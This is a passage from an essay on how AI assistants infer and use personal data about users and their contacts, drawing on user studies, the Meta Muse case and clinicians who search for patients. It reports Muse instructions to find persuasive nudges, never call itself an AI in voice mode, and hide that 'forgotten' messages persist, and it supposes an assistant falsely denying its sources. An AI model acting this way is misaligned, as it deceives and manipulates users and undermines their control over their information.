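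When someone applies a pattern learned from people who disclosed their pregnancies to a person who didn't, any complaint has to be against whoever applies it, and it depends on what they do with the result. The people who disclosed were entitled to talk about their own pregnancies. Learning from volunteers is also acceptable in general, because medicine depends on it, and the same kind of knowledge lets an assistant warn a heavily indebted user away from a risky loan. Better consent forms wouldn't protect the person who didn't disclose, since the consent that matters came from somebody else, but limits on use can.

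### What friends' data reveal

What friends disclose about themselves, like what strangers disclose, can reveal facts a person never shared. *You Are Who You Know* (Mislove et al., 2010) found that some traits of a social network's users could be inferred with high accuracy when only 20 percent of users had revealed theirs. Friends tend to be alike, so a student whose friends all list the same college probably goes there too.

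In *Information Flow Reveals Prediction Limits in Online Social Activity* (2019), James Bagrow, Xipei Liu and Lewis Mitchell estimated how often an ideal program could guess the next word a person would write, using that person's posts, their friends' posts, or both. They collected more than 30 million posts from about 14,000 Twitter users, grouped around people and the 15 accounts each of them mentioned most. The friends' posts alone allowed about 95 percent of the accuracy possible with both. Posts from eight or nine friends were enough to match the accuracy possible with the person's own posts.

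This result is an upper limit for a perfect program, not a description of an existing one, and it measures how well someone's next word can be guessed, not whether their secrets can be learned. Still, if a person's friends keep posting, deleting the person's own account removes surprisingly little information about them.

Research on shadow profiles, which are records a service could assemble about people who never joined, comes closer to private facts. In *Leaking Privacy and Shadow Profiles in Online Social Networks*, David Garcia (2017) used data from Friendster, a defunct social network. He treated late joiners as non-members and tested whether earlier members' profiles and contact lists predicted the late joiners' relationship status and sexual orientation. They did, and the predictions improved as the network grew and as more members shared their contacts. But Garcia could test only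 people who eventually joined, and those who never join may be harder to predict.

Garcia had to predict relationship status from statistical patterns among friends, but an assistant with access to one friend's mailbox may simply read that a couple has separated.

### What the friend is owed

The friend in the Saturday example wrote "so sorry about the two of you, come and stay at the weekend". The friend wrote this to help the user, and the assistant serves the same purpose if it answers the Saturday question by suggesting a visit. It would be strange to say that the assistant wronged the friend by reading the invitation.

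Suppose the friend had added that they were at home all week anyway, off work with depression. A month later the user asks the assistant to write to a mutual acquaintance explaining why a dinner is canceled, and the draft mentions the depression. A decent user wouldn't repeat that, so the assistant shouldn't either. An assistant that handles someone's mail takes on the recipient's obligations along with their access. The user remains responsible for what they send, but may not notice the mention of depression or remember that it was told in confidence.

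One might also want the friend's own consent. Privacy International's *Are AI Assistants built for us or to exploit us?* describes a fictional user, Layla, whose assistant asks how she is feeling after an argument with a relative the night before. The relative had probably not agreed to be recorded. It is at least possible to ask everyone in a room before turning on a microphone, but an assistant that needed permission from every sender couldn't search an inbox at all. People have also long shown letters to secretaries and spouses without asking the writer.

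A secretary, however, reads for one employer and forgets most of it. The friend could expect the user to read the message and perhaps mention it to somebody, but had less reason to expect a company's software to extract facts about them and file those facts under their name. This suggests a limit that doesn't depend on asking: the assistant may use a message to help its recipient, but it shouldn't build a lasting record of the sender beyond what that help requires.

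Some records would pass this test, such as the note of friends' dietary restrictions in Meta's dinner example. The note benefits the friends, one of whom may have a nut allergy.

The former partner is in a weaker position than the friend. They didn't write the message, which may give only one side of the separation. If the assistant stores a note that the partner behaved badly, the user can find and correct it, but the partner doesn't know it exists.

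One participant in Shaikh and colleagues' study was surprised that the system's propositions named friends. Another found that the system had confidently inferred an entirely false proposition from a phishing email. Most of an inbox comes from other people, so strangers can also cause an assistant to infer false facts about its user.

### Muse's files on users and their contacts

Time's reporter Harry Booth examined the internal instructions of Meta's Muse agent in October 2026 and found that it updates files every hour on its user and on the people the user has mentioned in chats or in messages and emails it has read. The files record how the user and each contact met, what interests they share and what they have quarreled about, along with the "tensions and alliances" in the user's social group. Muse also writes files about people who don't use it. *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears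 for non-users* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) reported that there is no way to opt out.

The instructions also tell Muse to infer users' goals, including those they "have not said out loud". A nightly process analyzes the day's conversations. Muse is supposed to notice which prompts work on a particular person, and the instructions give a sample note: "This user responds better to short nudges after 10 PM". They also tell Muse to strengthen its relationship with the user by picking up inside jokes and memorable phrases, and never to call itself an AI in voice mode.

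A Meta spokesperson did not dispute these findings and told Time that Muse remembers what matters most to its users, "including information about others that you choose to share", so that it can be a helpful assistant. That description fits a user who tells Muse about a friend's allergy, but it doesn't fit the friend's message very well, because the user chose only to connect the inbox where the message arrived.

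Meta has a better answer on secrecy. Users can open the files through Muse's file browser and export a copy, which is how anyone could read the instructions. Meta says it doesn't share the data on a user's virtual machine with its advertising systems or with other people's agents. If so, a person with nine friends on Muse has nine separate files, and nobody combines them into the kind of prediction Bagrow and colleagues describe. At launch Meta also promised a version, due later in 2026, that would encrypt the whole machine with a key only the user holds. These protections benefit both the user and the friend, but the friend can't open the file, correct it or check that Meta keeps it separate.

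Some information does leave the machine. According to the instructions, Muse agents "teach each other through shared lessons", for example about when nudges are most persuasive, after removing names and other identifying details. Meta told Time that it uses these lessons to improve the product overall and doesn't pass them directly between users' machines. Removing names protects the people the lessons came from, but it does little about the problem Barocas and Nissenbaum identified, because a lesson about how recently separated people respond late at night works on other recently separated people even if it contains no names.

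Meta's main answer on control is that users can always tell Muse to "forget" specific things. Time found that this does not necessarily erase the message in which the user mentioned them. The instructions include the line, "Do not tell the user that their original messages may remain visible". A careful user could still find the message in the chat. But someone who asks Muse to forget a friend's depression will probably believe the information is gone, and may tell the friend so.

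## What users expect, and whether surprise matters

Someone who believes that Muse has forgotten a friend's depression is wrong about how Muse works, and may be unpleasantly surprised when the subject comes up again. People often call an assistant's answer creepy because they didn't realize the assistant had the information or could infer it. User studies can show when people are surprised in this way, but whether the surprise gives them grounds for complaint is a separate question.

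### Showing people what ChatGPT could conclude

Monteiro and colleagues had 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States upload their chat histories. A research tool drew inferences from up to 100 of each person's recent conversations. The participants then rated 215 of these inferences on five-point scales, which included accuracy and how comfortable they were with the system having made each inference.

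The 18 participants were mostly comfortable with the inferences, rating their comfort 4.0 out of 5 on average. When asked about their feelings afterward, they gave "interested" an average of 4.33 and "upset" 1.67. Still, 14 of the 18 gave a low comfort rating to at least one inference. Comfort fell sharply when an inference felt like a violation of the person's boundaries, and fell further when they had not expected it.

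| How participants rated the inference | Inferences | Mean comfort (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither intrusive nor surprising | 82 | 4.82 |
| Intrusive but not surprising | 12 | 3.17 |
| Intrusive and surprising | 23 | 1.74 |

When one study participant saw that the system had inferred she might be socially isolated, she said, "Oh, my God, it knows." She didn't dispute the inference, but she hadn't realized the system could make it from her earlier chats. Some version of this concern was raised by 15 of the 18 participants.

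Participants were uncomfortable with more inferences that they rated as inaccurate (22) than accurate (15). In one case, the tool had treated a detail from a job advertisement the participant had pasted in as a fact about them. Another participant had brainstormed for a course called "acting for business", and the tool had recorded an interest in acting. Most participants indicated that their comfort depended on whether the use matched their reason for typing the information, which is close to what contextual integrity would predict.

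Participants also cared who would use the inferences. Mean comfort was 3.75 for the AI company using them to improve later conversations, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for third-party tools acting on the user's behalf. Even the nine participants with high general concern about privacy averaged 3.56 for the company. Several explained that they had chosen to deal with OpenAI but not with anyone else. Participants were less comfortable with the company using inferences about relationships (3.11) than inferences about interests (4.17). That suggests the Saturday user might mind an inference about the separation more than one about restaurants.

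These ratings have several limitations. The statement about intrusiveness ("a violation of my personal boundaries") is so similar to the one about comfort that a strong link between them was almost guaranteed. Each recipient was paired with only one purpose, so the ratings can't show whether people object to advertisers having the information or to its use for advertising. About half the participants found "third-party tools" too abstract to tell apart from advertisers, and participants gave 137 of the 215 inferences the same rating for both. The participants were also young, used to AI and willing to upload their chats to a research tool. They read the inferences on a research dashboard, which is different from seeing an assistant use one to suggest things to do on Saturday.

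### Opening the mailbox

Monteiro and colleagues' participants judged conclusions drawn from their past conversations with ChatGPT. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, asked 300 US adults who used ChatGPT at least monthly whether they would give a chatbot more information. Respondents answered on a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree), with 50 as neutral.

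| Willing to give a chatbot access to | For more personalized answers | For a premium subscription worth $200 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot history | 62.9 | 61.1 |
| Search history | 34.9 | 36.8 |
| Device | 21.4 | 26.7 |
| Email | 16.6 | 24.7 |

On average, respondents clearly rejected the trade for everything except chatbot history, and a $200 subscription hardly changed that. Tran and colleagues write that the rejection was "uniformly" shared, which is too strong, because the answers varied so much that some people must have answered above 50 even for email.

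Respondents were far more willing to let a chatbot use their chatbot conversations than their email, even though they rated the conversations as more sensitive, so sensitivity can't explain the difference. A likelier explanation is that the chatbot had already taken part in those conversations, while the email came from elsewhere, much of it from other people. Respondents may also have been thinking of their whole mailbox, including bank statements and password resets. They answered before Google released Personal Intelligence, so most were probably imagining the benefits rather than judging from experience.

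In another part of the survey, each person judged 30 short scenarios in which someone shared their ChatGPT conversations with an outside organization. The researchers varied seven details, including the recipient, the purpose and whether the user had consented. Sharing without telling the user lowered appropriateness ratings by about 4 points out of 100, compared with asking first. Telling the user without asking made no detectable difference. Leaving identifying details in the conversations lowered ratings by about 2 points. Respondents rated sharing with hospitals, insurers and big technology companies about the same, and they rated sharing for advertising no worse than sharing for research.

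Tran and colleagues' result seems to contradict Monteiro and colleagues, who found a large gap between recipients. But that gap was between the company that runs the chatbot and everyone else, and advertisers and tools differed little. In Tran and colleagues' scenarios, the conversations had always gone to someone other than that company. Both results therefore fit the idea that people care most about whether information leaves the place where they put it. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) offers some support from 80 older adults, who were slightly more comfortable with an assistant using their data (5.50 out of 7) than with it passing the data to clinicians (5.28) or care partners (5.05). Another possible explanation for Tran and colleagues' result is that people who read 30 nearly identical paragraphs stop noticing most of the details.

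### When an assistant remembers a disability

People who depend on an assistant's memory have more to gain from it than most users, and more chances to see it go wrong. For *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States, most of whom used an assistant at least twice a week. Seven welcomed memory because they didn't have to explain their needs again, which matters a good deal to someone who types slowly.

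Several participants also said their assistants used personal facts in the wrong context. One participant with muscular dystrophy had told an assistant that caregivers prepare things for them in the morning. Now, whenever it suggests a glass of water before bed, it adds that the caregivers should loosen the cap on the bottle, even when no caregiver will be there. When the same participant asked where to have dinner with a friend, the assistant said the idea didn't fit their diet. Another participant, who did research for clients, found that the assistant had listed organizations they had never worked for as their employers.

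The opposite failure was just as common. Five participants said that an assistant had ignored a physical limit they had mentioned. One told the assistant about a condition that prevents them from standing, and it then warned them not to stand up too quickly. These users had expected the assistant to use this information and felt let down when it didn't.

Participants disagreed about whether sharing personal information with an assistant was safer than sharing it with a person. Six found it easier to tell an assistant, because it doesn't judge them and can't cancel a ride, as a driver might, after learning that the passenger is blind. Three told assistants less than they would tell someone they trusted, because they were thinking of the company that keeps the records. Taheri and colleagues conclude that both groups applied similar standards to different recipients. That is plausible, but two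 of the three cautious participants were among those who used assistants least, so inexperience may explain part of the difference.

Two participants thought it was acceptable for the assistant to bring up an old fact only if the fact was relevant. One added that nobody can predict when that will be. This is a problem for topic rules that users might set ahead of time, although a rule such as "use it for safety" leaves some of the judgment to the assistant.

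Twelve interviews can show how people reason but not how common their views are. These participants were mostly experienced with technology, and they could report only the uses of their data that they had noticed. If an assistant had changed an answer because of a participant's disability and not said so, the participant probably would not have known.

### What people say and what they do

It is hard to find good national figures on whether people want assistants to read their email, photos or social media. The closest come from companies with something to sell. According to Chain Store Age, a survey by the marketing company Quad found that 54 percent of Americans dislike the idea of giving AI access to their shopping history. QuestionPro, which sells survey software, reports that about a quarter of its respondents would let AI manage a calendar. These figures are weak evidence about Gemini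 or Muse, and people might let an assistant read their calendar but not manage it.

Taheri and colleagues cite a survey that the American Foundation for the Blind published in 2026. Sixty percent of respondents said they would prefer an AI reader to a human one for sensitive documents if the tool neither saved nor shared the images. Only 17 percent of disabled respondents would prefer the AI reader if a technology company received the images.

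Better polls exist on information that people share themselves, and they show that many people share medical information while worrying about its privacy. KFF, a health policy organization, found in early 2026 that 77 percent of US adults were concerned about the privacy of medical information given to AI tools. Of those who used AI for health information, 41 percent had uploaded material such as test results or a doctor's notes. Among people who had shared medical information, 65 percent were concerned about its privacy. The sample was nationally representative and, according to the polling firm SSRS, included 1,343 adults. In June, half of the 1,919 US chatbot users surveyed by Pew Research Center (2026) said they used chatbots to work out what was causing their symptoms.

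Many people also use AI in general while worrying about it. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) surveyed 2,002 adults and found that 70 percent were concerned about the risks of these systems. Of those who used them at least weekly, 31 percent turned to them for personal and emotional support. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) surveyed 5,154 US adults online and found that 48 percent of daily users said they were worried about AI.

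People can mean what they say about privacy and still share sensitive information. Someone worried about uploading a blood test may still do it because the doctor's next free appointment is in three weeks. Being careful is also easier for some people than for others. One of Taheri and colleagues' blind participants shares little with assistants but has a sighted spouse and a paid visual interpreter, and knows that many blind people have neither.

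Uploading a blood test is also a decision about a single document, so it doesn't show that a person is willing to have an assistant search ten years of mail. The closest behavioral evidence about mailboxes is that Muse is popular and that, by Zuckerberg's account, so is connecting it to email and calendars. So plenty of people will do what Tran and colleagues' average respondent refused to do. But people who sign up for a personal agent are the most likely to want it to have access to their mail, so its popularity doesn't show that anyone has changed their mind.

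### Two meanings of "expect"

To "expect" something can mean to think it is owed or to predict it. A mother may expect her son home by eleven in the first sense, even though she thinks he will probably turn up at one. People discussing privacy can easily confuse the two. Monteiro and colleagues measured surprise with the statement "I did not expect the system to make this inference about me", which is about prediction. A person could agree with it and still not object to the inference.

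The two meanings can come apart in either direction, as some of the earlier examples show.

| | The user thinks the use is acceptable | The user thinks the use is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The user saw it coming | A restaurant like the one in the old booking | An ad based on Gmail, for someone who has read about Google's October change |
| The user did not see it coming | A warning about almonds, based on a clinic's email the user had forgotten | A prenatal yoga class |

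Most people would say the surprising almond warning is fine and the unsurprising ad is wrong, so whether a use of personal information is acceptable doesn't depend on surprise alone.

Monteiro and colleagues found tentative evidence of the same separation. They estimated how well each rating predicted comfort with a particular use of an inference, holding the other ratings fixed. For use by advertisers, each extra point of surprise was associated with about 40 percent lower odds of a higher comfort rating (the coefficient was −0.51, and e^−0.51 ≈ 0.60). For third-party tools, the odds were about 31 percent lower. For use by the AI company, surprise had no detectable effect. Comfort with that use was instead predicted by how intrusive the inference felt and how useful it was, with each extra point of usefulness more than doubling the odds. The study had 18 participants and could easily have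 missed a small effect of surprise, but the result suggests that people can be surprised by an inference and still be content for their assistant to use it.

### What surprise might be evidence of

Surprise can be a sign that a user never consented. Dougherty argues that the scope of consent depends on the evidence about what someone agreed to. If so, that evidence includes what people who saw the same screen would have foreseen. The explanation probably failed if most users are surprised, but a single surprised user may have skipped it.

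Explanations do seem to fail often. One of Taheri and colleagues' participants learned only during the interview that assistants keep memories. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 users for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* and found that their ideas of how memory works were often incomplete. Rutgers researchers asked people to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, and the average score was 48 percent, about what guessing would give. Daily users scored 49 percent, although 82 percent of them said they understood the basics.

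A user may expect an assistant to use their personal information without having agreed to it, just as someone who leaves a bicycle unlocked outside a station may expect to lose it but hasn't given it away. A user can also be surprised by something they did agree to, perhaps because they forgot, or because they asked the assistant to use its imagination. Surprise is therefore a reason to check what the user agreed to, though there may be nothing wrong.

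Surprise can also be unpleasant in itself. One participant in Monteiro and colleagues' study saw an inference about persevering under strain, drawn from her chats about caregiving and coursework. She said it brought back memories of those struggles and made her uncomfortable, partly because she hadn't expected to see it. An assistant that unexpectedly brings back such memories while helping someone plan a weekend does them a small harm, even if they consented to every use of their information. A large enough benefit can outweigh that harm.

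Unpleasant surprise can't be the only thing people object to, so a company can't solve the problem just by hiding what it knows. Duhigg reported that some women reacted badly to advertisements that revealed Target's guess that they were pregnant, so Target mixed the baby products with unrelated items, such as lawn mowers, to make the selection look random. The new booklets no longer startled the women who received them, but Target was still acting on its guesses about their pregnancies. Most people who object to the original booklet would object to the disguised one too, perhaps more strongly.

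A better explanation of that objection is that the women had lost some control over how they presented themselves. James Rachels argued in *Why Privacy Is Important* (1975) that people need to control who knows what about them because they behave differently with a boss, a friend and a spouse, and those differences are part of what makes the relationships distinct. Andrei Marmor's *What Is the Right to Privacy?* (2015) bases the right on people's interest in having a reasonable measure of control over how they present themselves to others. On this view, surprise matters because people feel it when they discover that another party has been seeing something about them that they hadn't chosen to show.

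Users choose how to present themselves to software. One of Monteiro and colleagues' participants used ChatGPT mainly for work and didn't think it needed to remember anything about family or feelings. A participant in Taheri and colleagues' study uses ChatGPT without an account so that it can't build up a picture of them and judge them. The Saturday user has presented themselves as a person with a free weekend, and an assistant that builds its answer around a pregnancy and a separation isn't treating them as the person they presented.

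Marmor's word "reasonable" matters because nobody has complete control over the impressions they give, and friends notice things all the time. A user who connects their mail to an assistant deliberately gives up some of this control, but isn't inviting the assistant to reinterpret them whenever it can. Loss of control is the most convincing reason to take surprise seriously, but it also makes surprise less important, because a person can lose control over how others see them and never find out. The women who received the disguised booklets lost as much control as those who received the obvious ones.

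### Welcome surprises and worn-out ones

Some of the most useful things an assistant can do are surprising. Few people would complain if it noticed that they were heading to the wrong airport for their flight, although models are still poor at catching such mistakes. Users can also enjoy a surprising inference. One participant in Monteiro and colleagues' study said the tool had shown him patterns he would have missed in his own chat logs, and compared it to a journal. Forbidding every surprising use would mean giving up these benefits.

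Counting only unwelcome surprises is a sensible way to defend surprise as a test, but the test then depends mostly on whether the user welcomes what the assistant does. The reasons for welcoming the almond warning but not the yoga class would be just as good if the user had expected both.

At the other extreme, some people are no longer surprised by what an assistant does with their information, but they haven't approved of it either. The participant whose assistant keeps mentioning the bottle cap has given up correcting it and scrolls past. Another told Taheri and colleagues that they were so used to adapting to their environment that they felt a kind of apathy about how companies design these products.

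This kind of resignation predates chatbots. In *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (2015), Joseph Turow, Michael Hennessy and Nora Draper surveyed about 1,500 Americans on what marketers learn about them online. Fifty-eight percent agreed both that they wanted control over this information and that they had come to accept having little. A company that tested its assistant by counting surprised users would count few of these people, even though they want control.

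### When companies set the expectations

People's predictions depend largely on what companies have already done. If assistants routinely mention health records, users will come to expect it, and the practice will then pass a test based on prediction because it is widespread. Diamantis's worry about slow change applies fully here. A company could also make a practice unsurprising just by announcing it often enough.

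US courts, which ask whether a person had a reasonable expectation of privacy, have run into the same problem. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court imagined the government announcing on national television that it would now enter homes without a warrant. Nobody would then expect privacy at home, but the Court said that such expectations could not determine how far constitutional protection extends.

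Asking users what they feel entitled to is an improvement but not a complete solution, because people's sense of what they are owed also changes, though more slowly than their predictions. Someone who grew up with advertising in their inbox may see nothing wrong with it. At some point the argument has to rest on what people have at stake rather than what they expect. The Saturday user has an interest in deciding when to tell anyone about a pregnancy, and that interest is equally strong whether or not a company has warned them that its assistant might guess.

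Announcements still do some good, because a user who knows what an assistant does can disconnect the calendar, search for symptoms elsewhere or choose another company. That may be why Tran and colleagues' respondents rated being told about as highly as being asked. But a warning helps only people who can act on it. A user who has read about Google's October change can disconnect Gmail from Search, but the friend who wrote to them about the separation can't do this for the user's account, even after reading the same news story.

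## Using a fact silently, naming its source, or asking first

Users see settings and announcements before they ask any particular question. Once a user has asked about Saturday and the assistant has retrieved the pregnancy searches, it still has to decide how to respond. Suppose it would otherwise have included two wine bars in its list. It could leave them out without giving a reason, or leave them out and say that the list reflects recent searches. It could also ask, before suggesting anything, whether there is anything to take into account.

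| | Leave out the wine bars silently | Say the list reflects recent searches | Ask if there is anything to take into account |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user learns | Nothing | That searches shaped the list, but not which ones or how | Nothing about what the assistant has retrieved |
| What the user can correct | Nothing, unless they notice the gap | The use of their searches, and the guess if they work out what it was | The plan, by stating a need or saying there is none |
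| What may hurt | Losing options to a wrong guess | Discovering that the assistant looked at the searches | Having to decide whether to disclose the pregnancy |
| What someone beside them sees | An ordinary list | A reason to ask what the user has been searching for | The question, and whatever the user types in reply |

Using a fact silently exposes the user least, but it also leaves mistakes uncorrected. If the searches were for a sister, the assistant may leave wine bars out of its suggestions for months, and the user's failure to book one will seem to confirm its guess. If the user asks why there are no wine bars, the assistant must either reveal the guess or lie with an invented reason, such as "I thought you'd like somewhere quieter."

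Naming a source helps the user more when the source is specific. A user told that a list reflects "recent searches" might think of the museum they looked up on Tuesday and miss the search that actually shaped the list. If the assistant says "I left out wine bars because you searched for early pregnancy symptoms," the user can correct the guess at once, but anyone reading over their shoulder also learns about the search.

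An open question doesn't reveal what the assistant knows, provided the assistant asks it of everyone. If it asked only after finding something sensitive, regular users would soon learn what the question meant. The assistant should also accept the answer. If the user says "no, nothing", it should put the wine bars back on the list, because the user knows whether they are pregnant and the assistant is guessing. A user may say "nothing" just because someone else is listening, but they can still skip the wine bar.

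Sometimes the assistant can avoid the choice. It could keep a wine bar on the list and mention that the bar serves good alcohol-free drinks, which is useful to a pregnant user, a driver and many others. This won't work for the restaurant where the couple used to eat, because no harmless note would make that suggestion kinder.

### Nagel's case for leaving things unsaid

People constantly know things about one another that they don't mention. The philosopher Thomas Nagel defended this habit in his 1998 essay "Concealment and Exposure". *Concealment And Exposure*, D'Arcy's 2005 review of the book that reprints the essay, summarizes his argument. People's inner lives are too unruly to display in full, so they can get along only by holding a great deal back and tactfully ignoring much of what they notice in others. Nagel doesn't consider this dishonest, because everyone understands the conventions.

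Saying a known fact aloud can change a relationship even when nobody learns anything from it. Berstler's *The Structure of Open Secrets* describes a family in which everyone, including Chet, knows that his mother's will unfairly favored him. After the funeral, Chet says he is glad the will was so fair, and Amelia, the dead woman's granddaughter, agrees. If she had said what they both knew, he would have made a scene and withdrawn from the family. In Nagel's terms, she would have turned something people could ignore into something that "invites attention and a collective response". Nagel thought that some close relationships could not survive the resulting conflict.

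An assistant that says "I see you've been reading about early pregnancy" tells the user nothing new, but forces them to confirm it, deny it or change the subject. The user may not want to do any of these, and it makes little difference that no human is waiting for the reply.

The rest of Nagel's case is harder to apply to an assistant. According to Berstler, these conventions govern what people do with knowledge they already share. Two people jointly know a fact when both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Amelia and Chet meet this condition. A user and an assistant come close to meeting it if the user told the assistant about the pregnancy last week, and leaving out the wine bars without comment is then ordinary tact. But if the fact came from searches, the user may not know the assistant has it. The assistant is then keeping a secret from the user, even though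 it gives the same list.

The pregnancy is also only a guess. Unlike a friend who keeps quiet about something both people know, an assistant that keeps quiet about a guess could be wrong, and it gives up the easiest way to find out, which is asking the user.

Nagel wanted people to scrutinize each other less, as well as comment less. D'Arcy reports that he feared public opinion would subject people's inner lives to oppressive oversight without shared restraint. A tactful guest neither opens the host's bathroom cabinet nor mentions what is in it. A company whose software goes through people's mail and searches but never mentions them follows Nagel's advice about comment but not about scrutiny.

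Silence can also protect wrongdoers. Another review of the book, Gardner's *Concealment and Exposure and Other Essays*, notes that Nagel knew appeals to privacy had hidden serious abuses. Berstler's main example is the film industry's silence about Harvey Weinstein, and MIT's *Why open secrets are a big problem* quotes her judgment that such norms of silence are "often moral disasters". In this type of open secret, people can discuss neither the fact nor the silence about it.

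When Gemini doesn't mention a possible pregnancy, it spares the user an awkward moment and Google a complaint. One way to tell whether it is being tactful or protecting Google is to ask if it left anything out because of the user's searches. A tactful assistant would answer truthfully, so a false denial would mean it was protecting the company.

### Clinicians who look up their patients

Doctors and therapists face a similar choice when they search for a patient online, because the patient often doesn't know what the search turned up. *Do Therapists Google Their Patients?* (Eichenberg and Herzberg, 2016) reports a survey of 207 German-speaking psychotherapists, of whom 39.6 percent had looked for information about a patient, three-quarters of them without permission.

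Other surveys found lower rates. *Impact of experience of psychiatrists and psychiatry residents regarding electronic communication* reports that 31.7 percent of 195 psychiatrists and trainees in South Korea had searched for patients. Feng, Hu and colleagues (2024) reported a rate of 26.5 percent among 943 psychiatrists and psychologists in China in *Exploring the practice and attitudes of psychiatrists and psychologists towards patient-targeted googling*. Brown, Ryan and Harris (2014) reported 16.1 percent among Australian doctors of all kinds in *How Doctors View and Use Social Media*, but only one in eight of the doctors they approached took part.

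Many clinicians who search don't tell the patient. Of the German-speaking therapists who had searched, 31 percent always discussed the results in therapy, 32 percent sometimes did and 38 percent did not. The Chinese clinicians were more open, and 60.4 percent of those who searched sought consent first. Ben-Yakov, Kayssi and colleagues (2015), in *Do Emergency Physicians and Medical Students Find It Unethical to ‘Look up’*, surveyed Canadian emergency doctors and trainees, 64 of whom had used Google to research a patient. Only four reported telling the patient, while 29 trainees had told a senior colleague. In the Australian survey, 40 percent of doctors predicted that they would always discuss such information with the patient if they used it.

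Therapists seem to notice the problem more easily when they are the ones being looked up. In Eichenberg and Herzberg's survey, 91.3 percent had thought about patients looking them up, but only 15.5 percent had consciously considered the ethics or practice of looking up patients.

*Should psychiatrists 'Google' their patients?* (Ashby, O'Brien and colleagues, 2015) retells the case behind the best-known argument for searching. A 26-year-old woman asked surgeons to remove both her breasts as a precaution, citing a long family history of cancer. Her clinicians suspected she had made some of it up and searched online without telling her. Her two Facebook pages led them to conclude that she had a factitious disorder, in which people feign illness. Defenders of the search argued that ignoring any source would have been irresponsible when the warning signs were so strong, and that the discovery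 saved the surgeons from seriously harming her.

Critics asked why nobody had raised the doubts with her. They argued that a secret search avoids a difficult conversation, erodes trust and invades privacy. Ashby and colleagues add that the published account leaves out what the team told her when it refused the operation. The clinicians had the same problem as an assistant that silently drops the wine bars and then has to explain why.

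*Googling Patients* (Beer, 2022) rejects the privacy argument because anyone can read a public web page. Beer objects instead that a clinician who searches for a patient online bypasses the method patients accept, which is asking them. A patient who hears a question can ask why it matters or decline to answer, but can't respond to a search they don't know about. This is a good argument for asking the open question about Saturday, even when the assistant could get the same information from the user's records.

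Asking isn't always possible. One therapist in the German-speaking survey had a patient who planned to shoot himself, and searched for a gun club membership to find out whether he had access to a weapon. But psychiatrists disagree about using searches to assess risk. In *Assessing Digital Risk in Psychiatric Patients*, some trainees said their teams encouraged such searches, while others considered them an unjustified invasion of privacy.

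Ashby and colleagues suggest a middle course in which the clinician asks for consent and searches with the patient in the room. The patient can then point out if a page belongs to someone else with the same name. But they worry that psychiatric patients may feel unable to refuse, because refusing could look suspicious.

An assistant's user has connected the mailbox, whereas most of the therapists' patients had not consented to being looked up. But a mailbox is more private than a Facebook page, so a mistake can expose more. Curiosity is less of a concern with an assistant. Sixty percent of the therapists thought it was certainly among the motives for searching, perhaps unconsciously, but a retrieval system returns the clinic appointment because the date matches. The company may still have its own reasons for wanting the data.

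The biggest difference is that a patient may be hiding something dangerous. The surgeons had reason to think that the patient was deceiving them into harming her, and a suicidal patient may hide a gun. That is the strongest argument for searching behind a person's back, and it doesn't apply to someone planning a weekend. If the user hasn't mentioned a pregnancy, the assistant has no duty to uncover it.

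### What companion users want remembered

An AI companion is a chatbot that people talk to for company or role-play. Users have usually told the companion the facts themselves, so the two are closer to having the shared knowledge that tact requires. For *Before Bringing It Up*, an October study, Guo, He and Quan (2026) interviewed 14 users of companions and other virtual characters and drew their main findings from eight of them.

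These users preferred companions that acted on what they remembered without announcing it. One praised a companion for asking, "Has the jasmine batch you made last time dried yet?" Another described a role-play character who silently put the user's hand in his pocket, repeating an earlier gesture. Users disliked it when a companion brought up accurate memories at the wrong time. One was happily singing karaoke when the companion asked if she was okay, because she had been low two days before. Another wanted an iced drink on a hot day and got a reminder not to have anything cold.

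They wanted different kinds of control. One preferred the companion to ask before using what it remembered, and said of passing moods that "one week is enough". Three others talked about inspecting, correcting or deleting stored memories. Nobody objected to being asked, but Guo and colleagues rightly don't treat that as a preference for constant questions.

They used the interviews to develop a prompt that tells a model to choose among four ways of handling each remembered fact: ignore it, use it silently, mention it, or ask first. If the model asks, the question should be easy to decline and shouldn't reveal the fact. They also insist that "implicit use is still use", so a user who says "don't bring that up" hasn't given permission to use the fact silently. A prompt can't fully enforce this while the fact remains in the model's working memory.

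Deciding fact by fact works well in the Saturday example. The assistant could use the booking to judge the user's taste in food, keep the appointment hour free and say so, avoid the couple's restaurant without comment, and ignore the pregnancy searches unless the user raises the subject.

Two of the test cases show how hard it is to get the wording right. In one, a user who had just finished an exam wanted to celebrate. Without the new prompt, a model suggested putting aside the sleeplessness and the worries about failing, which brought them up. In the other, a user was losing sleep over "that thing", and the model's records contained two likely causes, a late project and a lease renewal. With the new prompt, the model refused to guess and mentioned neither. Both AI judges preferred the answer that named the two possibilities, which makes sense because the user had already raised the subject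 and needed help with it.

Across 400 pairs of answers, the two judges favored the new prompt by 15 and 23 percentage points. Much of that lead may have come from the prompt's general advice on conversation. In a smaller test on two models, Guo and colleagues compared the full prompt with a version that kept the general advice but dropped the memory rules, and the full prompt led by only 6 and 8 points. They haven't yet tested the answers on people.

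### Waiting for the user to ask

Under the rule that Venkatachary describes, Gemini should make no "proactive assumptions" about sensitive data but should discuss it if asked. That clearly forbids congratulating the user on a pregnancy, but it is less clear whether Gemini may leave out the wine bars. Leaving them out acts on an assumption even if Gemini never states it, so the rule probably forbids this too, and the user should get the same list as a stranger. If Google means only that Gemini shouldn't state the assumption, the rule could lead Gemini to use health information silently, when users are least able to challenge it. The nut allergy is an easier case because Gemini doesn't have to assume anything.

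This rule relies heavily on the user asking. Someone who asks whether a wine tasting is safe for them has raised the subject, but a user who doesn't realize that Gemini is using their searches has no reason to ask about them. Google also promises only that Gemini will discuss the data, not that it will explain how the data changed an answer.

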